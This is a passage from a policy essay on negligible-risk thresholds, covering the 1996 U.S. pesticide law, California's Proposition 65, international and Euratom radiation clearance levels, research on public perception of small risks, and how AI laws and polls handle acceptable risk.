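Food and Water, a campaign group in Vermont, opposed the act because 35 pesticides that the EPA might have banned could now stay in use. It also thought campaigners were giving up a useful slogan: "'No Cancer' is always a better rallying cry than 'A Little Bit of Cancer.'" Its count of 35 was a worst case, since the EPA had not concluded that all 35 violated the clause and some might fail the new standard anyway. But the group was right that the act legalized some carcinogenic residues. The National Campaign for Pesticide Policy Reform joined ten other groups in supporting the act, but disliked the exception for benefits.

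The toxicology consultant Daniel Byrd attacked the act from the other side in *Goodbye Pesticides?* (1997), published by the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation. He warned that the act could drive more than half of agricultural pesticides off the market, raise food prices and worsen the diets of poorer Americans.

Byrd's best argument concerned the extra safety factor for children. In 1993 the National Research Council had recommended that regulators consider an extra factor of up to ten when there was evidence of harm after birth and tests relevant to children were incomplete. Congress made ten the default but allowed a smaller factor where data supported it. Byrd acknowledged that the EPA already planned to use a smaller factor for many pesticides, so the forecast that half of all pesticides would be lost depended on lawsuits or later officials forcing the agency to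 be stricter.

Byrd also blamed the requirement to consider pesticides together on a Tulane University study published in June 1996. The study reported that some mixtures were more than 1,000 times as potent as the separate chemicals, but nobody could repeat the result, as the head of the laboratory acknowledged in 1997. The study may have hurried Congress, but the requirement did not depend on it. If two pesticides harm the same organ in the same way, it makes sense to add their effects even if neither makes the other more potent. Regulators already had to consider related substances under the 1954 law.

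### Why Congress could do what the EPA could not

The legal reason is that the EPA was trying to make an exception to a statute, which only Congress could amend. But Congress could have amended it at any time since 1958, and it had failed to agree on pesticide reform for more than a decade.

The EPA's defeat in court made agreement more likely. While the 1988 policy was in force, companies already had the exception they wanted, so they had little reason to make concessions. The ruling and the settlement put their products at risk on a fixed timetable. Byrd wrote that food processors recognised they would probably have to give something up. Al Meyerhoff, an NRDC lawyer, described both the clause and the new act as a "big hammer", which suggests that the NRDC valued the clause partly for the pressure it put on industry.

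Congress could also give each side a lasting change in the law. Turner argues that the EPA could have adopted the stricter standard for raw food under the old law. Even then, the agency could not legally have relaxed the clause in exchange, and a later administrator might have reversed the stricter policy. Congress put the protections for children and the summing of exposures into the statute, which made them much harder to withdraw.

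It probably helped that members did not have to vote for a number. Representative Pat Roberts, who managed the bill in the House, praised the standard for being "narrative rather than specific", because the EPA could adapt it as science advanced. Waxman told the House the act would ensure that pesticides presented "no danger to our children". A cancer risk of one in a million is very small but still a danger, so a bill that stated the figure would have been easier to attack.

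The 1996 act also restricted the states, as the NRC had tried to do with radioactive waste. States could no longer set their own pesticide residue limits without the EPA's permission, although they could still issue warnings. But the act made the federal standard for most food stricter, whereas the NRC had asked states to accept less control over waste that would also become less regulated.

A separate bill, H.R. 3200, would have extended a negligible-risk standard to the Delaney clauses on food additives, colours and animal feed. It never came to a vote in committee. Turner points out that those clauses had no loophole like the one for raw crops, so supporters had none they could offer to close in return for a threshold.

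## Thresholds that lasted: Proposition 65 and European clearance levels

The 1996 act left states free to issue warnings about pesticide residues, and California's best-known law on toxic chemicals, Proposition 65, relies on warnings. Voters approved it on 4 November 1986. It exempts exposures with a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in 100,000, ten times the FDA's figure. In 1988 international experts agreed on a radiation threshold of about 1 mrem a year, which the European Union later wrote into law. Both thresholds are still in use.

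### What Proposition 65 requires

Under Proposition 65, a business must give a warning when it exposes people to a chemical that California lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. It also must not release a significant amount of a listed chemical into a source of drinking water. Bloomberg Government's *CA's Proposition 65 Safe-Harbor Level Adds Clarity for Businesses* puts the list at about 900 chemicals. Companies with nine or fewer employees are exempt from both duties, according to a summary in the California Code of Regulations. Other companies have 12 months to start giving warnings after the state lists a chemical.

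A product that needs a warning is still legal. The warning does not mean that the product breaks any safety standard, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that runs the programme. California's threshold therefore has smaller consequences than those of the NRC and the EPA. A pesticide above the EPA's threshold could lose its market, while a consumer product above California's usually needs only a label. California's threshold also limited a warning requirement that voters were creating at the same time, whereas the NRC had proposed to end existing controls, which gave the public something to lose.

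California voters approved Proposition 65 without a numerical risk threshold. Under the California Health and Safety Code (1986), a business need not give a warning if it "can show that the exposure poses no significant risk", assuming lifetime exposure. State regulations later defined "no significant risk" as no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for 70 years. Congress took a similar approach to pesticides in 1996.

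If all 39 million Californians faced that risk from a single source, about 390 would develop cancer from it over 70 years, or five to six a year. The exemption applies to each exposure separately, so someone who used ten products at the limit could face a combined risk of one in 10,000.

Unlike the Delaney clause, the regulations also allow a different risk level where "sound considerations of public health support it". In a letter to OEHHA, the state's chamber of commerce and other business groups gave the example of chemicals that form in food during necessary cooking (CalChamber 2014).

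### Calculating the limit for one chemical

OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Development of Safe Harbor Levels* (2001) describes how the state converts the risk level into a daily intake, called the "no significant risk level". A company whose product stays below that intake does not have to argue about cancer risk.

The calculation starts with the chemical's potency, meaning the added lifetime risk of cancer for each milligram that a person takes in daily per kilogram of body weight. Scientists often estimate potency from animal tests and assume that risk is proportional to dose at low doses. The limit is then

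daily limit = (1 in 100,000 × body weight) ÷ potency.

For the fungicide chlorothalonil, OEHHA's *Proposition 65 No Significant Risk Levels (NSRLs) for Carcinogens* (2021) gives a limit of 41 micrograms a day. For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, that figure implies a potency of about 0.017:

(0.00001 × 70) ÷ 0.017 = 0.041 milligrams, or 41 micrograms.

At the FDA's risk level of one in a million, the limit would be 4.1 micrograms. Because chemicals differ in potency, the same list allows 200 micrograms a day of cinnamyl anthranilate but only 0.001 micrograms of inhaled hexavalent chromium.

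The company then has to work out how much of the chemical its customers take in. If a food contained 2 micrograms of chlorothalonil per gram, the company would not need a warning if customers ate 20 grams a day (40 micrograms), but it would if they ate 25 grams (50 micrograms). Where the state has published no limit, the company must first calculate one itself.

Chemicals that harm reproduction have a stricter test. The state divides the highest dose with no observable effect by 1,000 instead of the usual 100. The limits for lead are 15 micrograms a day for cancer and 0.5 micrograms a day for reproductive harm (California Court of Appeal, 2015). A food that supplied 5 micrograms a day would pass the cancer test but still need a warning, because it would exceed the reproductive limit tenfold.

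### Who has to prove the risk is small

If someone sues over a missing warning, the business must prove that it qualifies for the exemption, which can be expensive even when the product is harmless. Mondaq's *Summary Judgement for Proposition 65 Defendants Remains Difficult* describes a case in which the plaintiff had no evidence of the level of exposure, but the court still required the defendant to establish that level with scientific data. A dissenting judge objected that most companies would settle such lawsuits whether or not they had merit, and called these settlements "judicial extortion".

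The California Court of Appeal also placed the burden on the company in a case about toluene in touch-up paint. The plaintiff asked for civil penalties, restitution, attorney fees and an order barring sales without warnings. Penalties can reach $2,500 for each violation, so a company that sells thousands of items has a strong reason to avoid a trial.

Posting a warning without finding out whether the law requires it is the cheapest way for a business to avoid a lawsuit. OEHHA's *What if there is no safe harbor level?* acknowledges that estimating exposure can be very complex, but discourages unnecessary warnings. The agency explains that a warning means a business knows or believes it is exposing people to a listed chemical. A shopper who reads one therefore cannot tell whether the company measured an exposure far above the limit or never measured anything.

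Companies sometimes prove their case. Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Of Appeal Upholds "Safe Harbor" Exemption From Prop 65 Warnings* reports that the court accepted the exemption for lead in fruit products. In another case, the California Court of Appeal upheld a judgment for a business against OEHHA. The court noted that the list includes chemicals known to cause cancer in animals, while the exemption depends on whether an exposure poses a significant risk to humans. The Delaney clause did not allow that distinction for Red No. 3.

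Some of the fiercest disputes have been about the warnings rather than the one-in-100,000 level. California listed the weedkiller glyphosate after the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it in 2015 as a probable human carcinogen. Monsanto and several farm groups sued in 2017 over the requirement to warn customers that products containing it were known to cause cancer. The exemption applies to glyphosate as it does to other listed carcinogens. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Prop 65 What Happens in California Isn't Staying in California* (2023) overlooks this when it states that the listing required a warning on any product containing glyphosate.

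Companies have little reason to attack the threshold, since without it they would have to warn about any detectable exposure. Campaigners can accept it because the company has to supply the evidence. Both sides' positions may explain the threshold's survival better than its numerical value, which is looser than the one the D.C. Circuit rejected for food colours.

### The international threshold for radiation

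In March 1988, while the NRC's commissioners were asking for a single exposure number, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Energy Agency convened an international expert group in Vienna to draft advice on the same problem. Both the NRC and the EPA took part. In *International Guidance on the De Minimis Issue*, NRC official Cunningham (1988) sent the draft to colleagues and predicted that it would give the NRC a basis for its own policy.

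The experts reached their individual dose in two ways. They first looked for a risk so small that people would not spend much of their own money to reduce it. Most proposals put this at an annual risk of death between one in 10 million and one in a million. The group assumed a risk of about 1 in 100 per sievert, which gave

1 in 10 million ÷ 1 in 100 per sievert = 10 microsieverts a year

at the lower end, and 100 microsieverts at the upper end. It then compared these doses with natural radiation, which averages about 2,000 microsieverts a year. Like the NRC two years later, the experts argued that people ignore local differences in natural radiation, and they judged that a dose of one to a few per cent of the average was trivial. That gave a range of 20 to 100 microsieverts.

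In 1988, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that a radiation dose of some tens of microsieverts a year would be trivial. Because one person might receive doses from several exempt sources, they allotted only about 10 microsieverts (1 mrem) a year to each source.

The NRC's main criterion in 1990 was 10 mrem, ten times the international figure of 1 mrem. Estimates of radiation risk had increased by then. At the NRC's 1990 estimate, the annual risk from 1 mrem was still within the range the experts considered negligible, while the risk from 10 mrem was well above it.

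The international argument, like the NRC's comparisons, is weak evidence of public consent, but the draft was more open about this weakness. It described the evidence on people's preferences as limited and acknowledged that any decision would probably leave some people wanting further control.

### A limit based on the cost of analysis

The group's reasoning about collective dose was more original. Regulators normally compare the cost of reducing a dose with the value of the harm avoided. The group estimated that making this comparison costs at least several thousand dollars. If all the harm from a practice is valued at less than that, the analysis costs more than it could save.

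The IAEA had proposed a minimum value of a few thousand dollars for avoiding one person-sievert, which equals 100 person-rem. Dividing the cost of an analysis by this value gave a few person-sieverts. For a continuing practice, the experts settled on about 1 person-sievert for each year of operation, a tenth of what the NRC allowed. By the NRC's 1990 risk estimate, 1 person-sievert a year would cause an average of one death every 20 years.

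This goes some way towards answering Adler's complaint that nobody had a method for deciding when a threshold saves enough effort to justify its mistakes. But the answer depends heavily on the value placed on a dose. The NRC's later benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem equals $520,000 per person-sievert. With that value, an analysis costing $10,000 could be worthwhile if it avoided as little as

$10,000 ÷ $520,000 = 0.02 person-sieverts.

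A limit of 1 person-sievert would then be about 50 times too high to rest on the cost of analysis alone.

The experts also struggled to define a practice. For consumer products, they proposed counting national sales of each type of product together. For waste, they preferred to treat each landfill, or small group of neighbouring landfills, as a separate practice. They acknowledged that counting all of a country's landfills together would fit their principles better, but thought it would be very hard to administer. The estimated toll would rise from one death every 20 years for a single landfill at the limit to five deaths a year for 100 of them.

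Later that year the IAEA published its guide, *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (1988). The agency's page for the guide describes it as "a first international consensus". The guide was advice to governments, so each country still had to decide what to do with it.

### From microsieverts to becquerels

Inspectors cannot measure whether a lorryload of rubble will later give someone a dose of 10 microsieverts, so the 1988 draft recommended that regulators express exemptions in quantities that people can measure when material leaves regulatory control. The usual measure is becquerels per gram of material, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

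To make the conversion, modellers consider how people might be exposed to the material, such as by standing beside it, breathing its dust, swallowing traces of it or eating food grown near it. Suppose the most exposed person would receive 100 microsieverts a year from material containing 1 becquerel per gram of a radioactive substance. The limit would then be 0.1 becquerels per gram, which corresponds to 10 microsieverts a year.

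The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom*, adopted in December 2013, lists clearance levels for more than 200 artificial radioactive substances. They apply by default to any amount and any type of solid material. The level is 0.1 becquerels per gram for cobalt-60 and caesium-137, 100 for tritium and 1,000 for iron-55. All the levels are powers of ten, so they are approximate.

For a mixture, an operator divides the concentration of each substance by its limit and adds the results. The total must be below one. Concrete with 0.05 becquerels of cobalt-60 and 20 becquerels of tritium per gram would pass:

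(0.05 ÷ 0.1) + (20 ÷ 100) = 0.7.

If the cobalt-60 rose to 0.09 becquerels, the total would be 1.1, and the concrete would fail even though each substance was below its own limit. This prevents a company from using the full allowance for every substance at once.

Material above the listed limits can still qualify if a specific assessment shows that doses to the public will be around 10 microsieverts a year or less. The directive requires the risk to be so low "as to be of no regulatory concern", which is close to the phrase that caused trouble for the NRC, "below regulatory concern". The table compares the directive's criteria with the earlier ones.

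| | International draft, 1988 | NRC policy, 1990 | Euratom directive, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual dose per year from artificial substances | About 1 mrem | 10 mrem, or 1 mrem for widely distributed material | About 1 mrem |
| Collective dose per year | About 100 person-rem | 1,000 person-rem | No limit in the exemption criteria |
| Must the practice be justified? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Published limits per gram | No | No | Yes |

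European regulators therefore kept the principle of justification, which the NRC had abandoned in 1990, but they dropped the collective limit.

The directive also lets material containing natural radioactive substances qualify if it adds up to about 1,000 microsieverts a year, a hundred times the dose allowed from artificial ones. The IAEA's guides defend the separate treatment on the grounds that natural substances are already widespread, which makes strict control less practical. Under LNT, though, a given dose carries the same risk whatever its source. The difference suggests that cost and practicality influenced these thresholds at least as much as the size of the risk.

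### Clearance with conditions

Clearance is the release of slightly radioactive material from regulatory control. In its 2023 clearance guide, the IAEA distinguishes generic clearance, after which the owner may use the material for anything, from specific clearance for a particular destination, such as a landfill or a furnace. Both use the 10-microsievert criterion, and doses in unlikely scenarios must stay below 1,000 microsieverts a year. The regulator can usually allow higher concentrations under specific clearance because it knows where the material is going.

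The guide deals with some of the problems that Miller raised about American landfills in 1990. It recommends a formal agreement between the sender and the recipient, and suggests that the recipient return receipts to show the material arrived. Metal cleared for melting should go straight to the furnace rather than through scrap dealers, who might sell it for another use. If the destination would need continuing oversight to keep people safe, the regulator should not clear the material.

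These conditions make specific clearance easier to defend than a general exemption, but they also reduce the savings, because a company still has to arrange a destination, document the transfer and wait for confirmation.

The IAEA is less convincing on public consent. Its guide recommends consulting people and addressing their concerns with respect, and suggests comparing the doses with those from natural radiation and air travel. The NRC made both comparisons in 1990, and they persuaded few of its opponents. The IAEA also advises regulators not to add safety margins just to win acceptance. Its companion guide on exemption explains that the models behind the limits are already very cautious. That is a reasonable technical argument against further margins, but it does not address the concerns of people who object to receiving any of the material.

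### Recycling metal at Fessenheim

The directive permits countries to clear material but lets national authorities set the levels, so a government can keep more material under regulatory control than its neighbours do. France's choice may affect a large amount of material from the dismantling of Fessenheim, a nuclear plant near the German border that closed in 2020. The French government authorised the dismantling in May 2026 and set a deadline of June 2048, according to Le Trois' *Un décret autorise le démantèlement de l'ancienne centrale nucléaire de Fessenheim* (2026).

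Mermoud (2026), in *La France lance un immense chantier de démantèlement nucléaire à Fessenheim*, reports that dismantling the Fessenheim nuclear plant will produce about 405,000 tonnes of material, 95% of it not radioactive. EDF, the state-owned electricity company that owns the plant, plans to send the other 5%, roughly 20,000 tonnes, to the national radioactive waste agency's specialised disposal sites in eastern France rather than to ordinary landfills.

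For metal, EDF instead wants to build a plant beside the old reactors to melt and recycle slightly radioactive scrap from all over France, including steam generators from other nuclear plants. Construction would begin in 2027 and recycling in 2031. finanzen.at's *Fessenheim-Pläne* (2026) puts the potential total at 500,000 tonnes and the investment at about €450 million, or about €900 per tonne before running costs.

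American steelmakers had little reason to accept such metal. EDF avoids that difficulty by building its own furnace, which would also give inspectors one place to check instead of many. But using a single site also concentrates the opposition, and the project has revived tension in an area where people on both sides of the border had argued about the nuclear plant for years.

In November 2026 France's environmental authority asked EDF to revise the plans. Much of its criticism was unrelated to radiation. The project would destroy about ten hectares of wetlands, and the authority thought EDF had assessed this damage wrongly. It also questioned the use of lorries when the site had a railway connection and lay beside a canal. On radiation, it advised EDF to state clearly that waste with higher radioactivity would also arrive at the plant, even though only very slightly radioactive metal would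 be recycled. EDF would have to explain how it planned to keep the two apart.

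## How people judge very small risks

Both the 1988 international guidance on radiation and the NRC's 1990 policy assumed that people care little about very small risks. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small risk or how threatened they would feel by it. People ignore many small risks, but they also pay extra to eliminate a risk, resist even slight increases in risk, and often react to a one-in-a-million risk much as they do to a one-in-100,000 risk.

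### Paying for zero

In *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) surveyed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper examined a fictitious insecticide or toilet cleaner. The interviewer said that the current product caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles, and asked how much more the shopper would pay for safer versions.

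Parents of young children would pay an extra $1.84 for an insecticide that cut both risks from 15 to 10 in 10,000. They would pay another 54 cents for a further cut from 10 to 5, and another $5.71 for the final cut from 5 to zero. Shoppers without young children, and those who considered the toilet cleaner, also valued the final cut at least four times as much as the middle one.

Economic theory predicts that each further reduction in risk is worth slightly less than the one before. Viscusi and colleagues suggest that people overestimate small risks, and that eliminating a risk also spares them the worry and effort of thinking about it. Relief from worry is a real benefit, so paying extra to eliminate a risk is not necessarily a mistake. But this preference is a problem for any negligible-risk threshold, because the regulator stops just before the reduction that people value most.

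The shoppers reacted even more strongly to increases in risk. The interviewer asked what discount would persuade them to accept one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles. Between 62% and 77%, depending on the product and injuries, said the bottle would be too risky to buy at any price. Parents who did name a figure for the insecticide wanted a discount of $3.19 on average, although they had valued a reduction in risk of the same size at about 37 cents. In an earlier trial with five more injuries of each kind, almost everyone refused.

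This may help explain why the NRC's policy, which people could easily see as an increase in risk, met more resistance than Proposition 65. The comparison is loose, because the shoppers answered hypothetical questions about poisonings and burns, not cancer. The increase they rejected was also 20 times the annual risk of fatal cancer that the NRC attributed to 10 mrem.

### One in 100,000 or one in a million

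The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) asked 83 University of Chicago law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students considered a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". Zeckhauser and Sunstein repeated the experiment with 67 Harvard law students in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009). The table gives the average amounts.

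| Risk eliminated | Chicago, plain description | Chicago, vivid description | Harvard, plain description | Harvard, vivid description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in a million | $71 | $133 | $59 | $212 |

If the students had valued the risks in proportion to their size, they would have paid about ten times as much to remove the larger one. With the plain description they offered 2.7 times as much at Chicago and 4.1 times as much at Harvard. With the vivid description the ratios fell to 1.8 and 1.2.

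The fall was statistically significant only at Harvard, where one group had just 13 students. The answer sheet may also have hidden some sensitivity to probability, because its highest option was "$800 or more", which left little room to record a tenfold difference. But other studies that Sunstein reviews also suggest that people respond little to differences in probability. In one, people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million.

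At least half of the Harvard students who read the plain description would pay $25 or more to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of cancer. At $25 each, a million people would pay $25 million to prevent one expected case, while the NRC's benchmark implies roughly $10 million per death avoided. Part of the difference may be the extra amount people will pay to bring a risk to zero, since the question was about eliminating the risk.

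A regulator who tightens a threshold from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million may therefore impose large costs on companies without making the public feel much safer. Law students are a narrow sample, but the result fits California's experience. Since the 1980s, the state has kept a threshold ten times looser than the FDA's.

### Risks that people ignore

People also apply informal thresholds. In an insurance experiment that Sunstein describes, they tended to treat a risk below a certain level as zero and to pay little or nothing to insure against it. Above that level, they would pay much more than the expected loss. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt.

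The answer might have been different if the researchers had described a lifetime of driving. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, so the total risk is

40,000 × 1 in 4 million = 1 in 100.

Sunstein thinks that a person may reasonably ignore a very small risk, but that a regulator should not do so when millions of people face it.

People similarly accept small radiation risks from air travel and smoke detectors. On the NRC's 1990 figures, the radiation from a return flight across the United States carries a fatal cancer risk of about 2.5 in a million, yet few passengers seem to consider it when they book. Households also bought smoke detectors that contained radioactive material. But people chose the flights and detectors and benefited from them, even if many did not know about the radiation. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that environmental risks provoke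 stronger reactions because somebody else imposes them, which makes people indignant. The people who demand protection also usually do not pay for it, so they have less reason to ask whether it is worth the cost.

People's reactions to a risk cannot depend only on whether they chose it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy a New Industry Emerges* describes how the public ignored official warnings about high levels of natural radon, while angry citizens blocked a plan involving soil with low-level radioactive waste, which state experts considered an insignificant threat. People don't choose to have radon in their basements either, so the more important difference may be that no company or agency is to blame for it.

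### Trust and comparisons with natural radiation

Sandman and colleagues compared these situations directly in an experiment reported in *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998). In 1993, they had 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina read a newspaper story and imagine living in one of the houses it described.

In one version, the houses contained natural radon. In another, someone had illegally made the foundations with sand from a nuclear waste store, and residents distrusted the state official in charge. In the third, the foundation sand turned out to contain natural uranium. The homeowners then read a radiation result for their house and answered questions about how threatened they felt, which the researchers combined into a score from 4 to 23.

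| Source of radiation | Lifetime risk of lung cancer | Information given | Average threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon | 40 in 1,000 | Risk figure | 13.9 |
| Nuclear waste | 1 in 100,000 | Risk figure | 12.6 |
| Nuclear waste | 1 in a million | Risk figure | 12.0 |
| Nuclear waste | 1 in 100,000 | Comparison with background, no risk figure | 10.9 |
| Nuclear waste | 1 in 100,000 | Risk figure and chart | 10.4 |
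| Natural uranium in sand | 1 in 100,000 | Risk figure | 9.8 |

The radon was 4,000 times as dangerous as the nuclear waste, but the homeowners found it only slightly more threatening, and the difference was not statistically significant. Whether the risk from the waste was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million also made no significant difference. The cause of the contamination mattered more. At the same risk, the waste scored 2.8 points higher than the natural uranium. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the word "nuclear", the illegal dumping and the distrusted official, because the story combined all three.

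Comparison with natural radiation reassured people. Homeowners who learned that their exposure was 200 times lower than the normal outdoor level felt less threatened and less angry than those who learned that their risk was 1 in 100,000. This seems to contradict the NRC's experience, since its comparisons with radiation in Denver and in brick houses persuaded few opponents.

The size of the dose may be part of the explanation. The NRC's 10 mrem was about one-thirtieth of average natural radiation, a much larger share than in the experiment. The stricter 1 mrem criterion, at about one three-hundredth, was closer to the experiment's share. The source of the comparison may also matter, since the NRC was defending its own policy. Every version of the experiment's story included a trusted university expert who offered independent testing, and Sandman and colleagues concluded that comparisons can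 work when they come from someone neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test the same comparison from a distrusted agency.

A comparison can also reassure people too much. By the experiment's figures, the normal outdoor level would carry a lifetime lung cancer risk of about 2 in 1,000. Sandman and colleagues acknowledge that some background levels are dangerous and that even a small addition may be worth preventing.

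The chart placed people's radon result on a scale, compared the risk with other causes of death and marked the level at which the EPA advised homeowners to reduce radon. The same researchers had found earlier that an official action level made risks easier to understand. A published threshold can therefore calm people, at least when it helps them decide whether to act in their own homes. By the experiment's figures, the EPA's radon level corresponded to a lifetime risk of about 20 in 1,000, or 20,000 times one in a million. Homeowners could decide for themselves whether to reduce radon below that level.

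*Public attitudes toward siting a high-level nuclear waste repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevada residents about the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, along with 1,201 people nationally. Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Energy Department to manage the site safely. The survey cannot prove that distrust caused the opposition, since people who already disliked the project may have come to distrust the department.

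### Consent and payment

In Nevada, offering people an annual payment did not significantly reduce opposition, although paying people might seem fair if they object because they bear a risk while others benefit.

Offering compensation reduced support for a nuclear waste site in two Swiss surveys. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept the site, first without compensation and then with it. Support fell from 50.8% to 24.6% among 305 residents and from 41.0% to 27.4% among 206 others, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post about their 1997 paper. The size of the payment made no difference.

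Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attributed the fall to the "crowding out" of civic motives. People who would accept a site because the country needed one may feel differently when they are offered money for it. Without the payment, half of the residents were willing to have a nuclear waste site nearby, so people do not always refuse an unwanted risk when somebody explains the need and asks for their agreement.

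Both cases involved large waste sites, which residents might reasonably consider more dangerous than a landfill with slightly radioactive rubbish. Still, the cases suggest that the NRC could not have saved its policy by sharing the industry's savings with the towns affected. Giving those towns a say might have helped more. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested a role for both strict federal standards and local control over how a repository operates, whereas the NRC wanted to stop states and towns from imposing stricter rules.

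### What polls about AI measure

Polls about AI often ask what people expect or worry about, not how much risk they would accept. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters who thought it unlikely might have put the chance at one in ten or one in a million. We can't tell from either group's answers what chance they would accept.

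Worry is also a poor guide to what people will demand from politicians. Only 6% of all voters in the same poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain's headline overstates this result, because people can care about a danger but put more immediate problems first, or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. The result suggests that a regulator could set a threshold for AI without much public attention at first. Sunstein warns that such indifference can end suddenly when an event makes a risk easy to imagine.

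Some polls come closer to asking about acceptable risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that a majority wanted expert-level AI either never built or built only after developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. But "safe" could mean no risk at all or a risk small enough to ignore, two outcomes that the Greensboro shoppers valued very differently.

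People agree more clearly that someone other than the developers should check AI systems. Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security, that only 2% fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, and that support for independent testing was strong. In Britain, 89% of respondents to an Ada Lovelace Institute survey supported an independent AI regulator, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more with safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting.

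The Queensland article compares AI with aviation, nuclear power and medicines, each of which has its own regulations. The comparison is a good argument for dedicated AI rules, but it does not show how strict they should be. Nuclear regulators alone have used limits of 1, 10, 25 and 100 mrem for different purposes. Supporters of an AI regulator might disagree just as much once it published a numerical limit.

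People may also want human involvement even when they believe a machine performs better. In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than people. Both AI and a human were preferred by 81%, while 14% wanted only a human and 3% only AI. Quinnipiac's analyst took this as a sign of distrust, but it could also be a sensible preference, because a human might catch some errors that the AI missed. Either way, evidence that a system is safer than a person might not persuade the public to let it work alone.

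Comparisons with other technologies can show that some very high risks are unacceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that AI researchers talk about a 10% chance of doom, although almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a journalist's judgement, but it is hard to dispute. The comparison doesn't help to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, since both are far below 10%. If a poll asked people to choose, many might give similar answers to very different numbers, a problem Sunstein found with arsenic.

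Some surveys cannot record small probabilities. In the survey reported in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a decade or two, using a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million had to choose either zero or at least 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. The survey also measured the risk people expected, which may be much higher than the risk they would accept.

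Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points coming from AI, and lists an estimate below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Three percent is 30,000 times one in a million. The paper also models how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth, but the answer depends on the values assumed in the model and is not evidence of what the public would accept. In the dispute over the NRC's policy, by contrast, critics could use the agency's own estimates of harm and argue about whether that harm was tolerable.

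AI also raises a question that the experiments with insecticide and arsenic did not address. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, the annual chance that one person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. If AI gave each of 8 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 people would die. If it instead carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, most likely no one would die. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but accepting a one-in-a-million risk from a chemical in drinking water does not mean accepting the same chance of human extinction.

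## Thresholds for AI in law and company practice

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have decided that some AI needs little or no regulation. Unlike the FDA's rule for drug residues, their laws do not set an acceptable probability of harm. Congress has not yet passed a federal AI law, but the AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with its own threshold. The table shows what each threshold measures. An "operation" is a single arithmetic step in training a model.

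| Threshold | What it measures | Who applies it | Effect of falling below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exemption for minor uses | The task a system performs | Company that supplies the system | No high-risk duties, but the company must register the system |
| EU threshold for general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Developer, subject to the European Commission | No presumption of "systemic risk" |
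| California and New York laws | More than 10²⁶ training operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Developer | Lighter duties or none |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department and a federal judge | Government cannot block the model |

### Minor uses in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for riskier uses. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. It has no rules for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games. The European Commission's *AI Act* says that the vast majority of AI systems in the EU are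 in this group.

Nobody has to calculate the risk of a particular spam filter, because the legislators judged whole categories of use in advance. The best argument for a radiation threshold was also that it would save analysis.

Some systems do trivial work in a sensitive area. A program that converts job applications into a standard format is part of recruitment, but it does not decide who gets the job. Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system qualifies if its intended purpose is any one of these:

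- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of something a person has already done;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's earlier assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
- to prepare for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people never qualifies.

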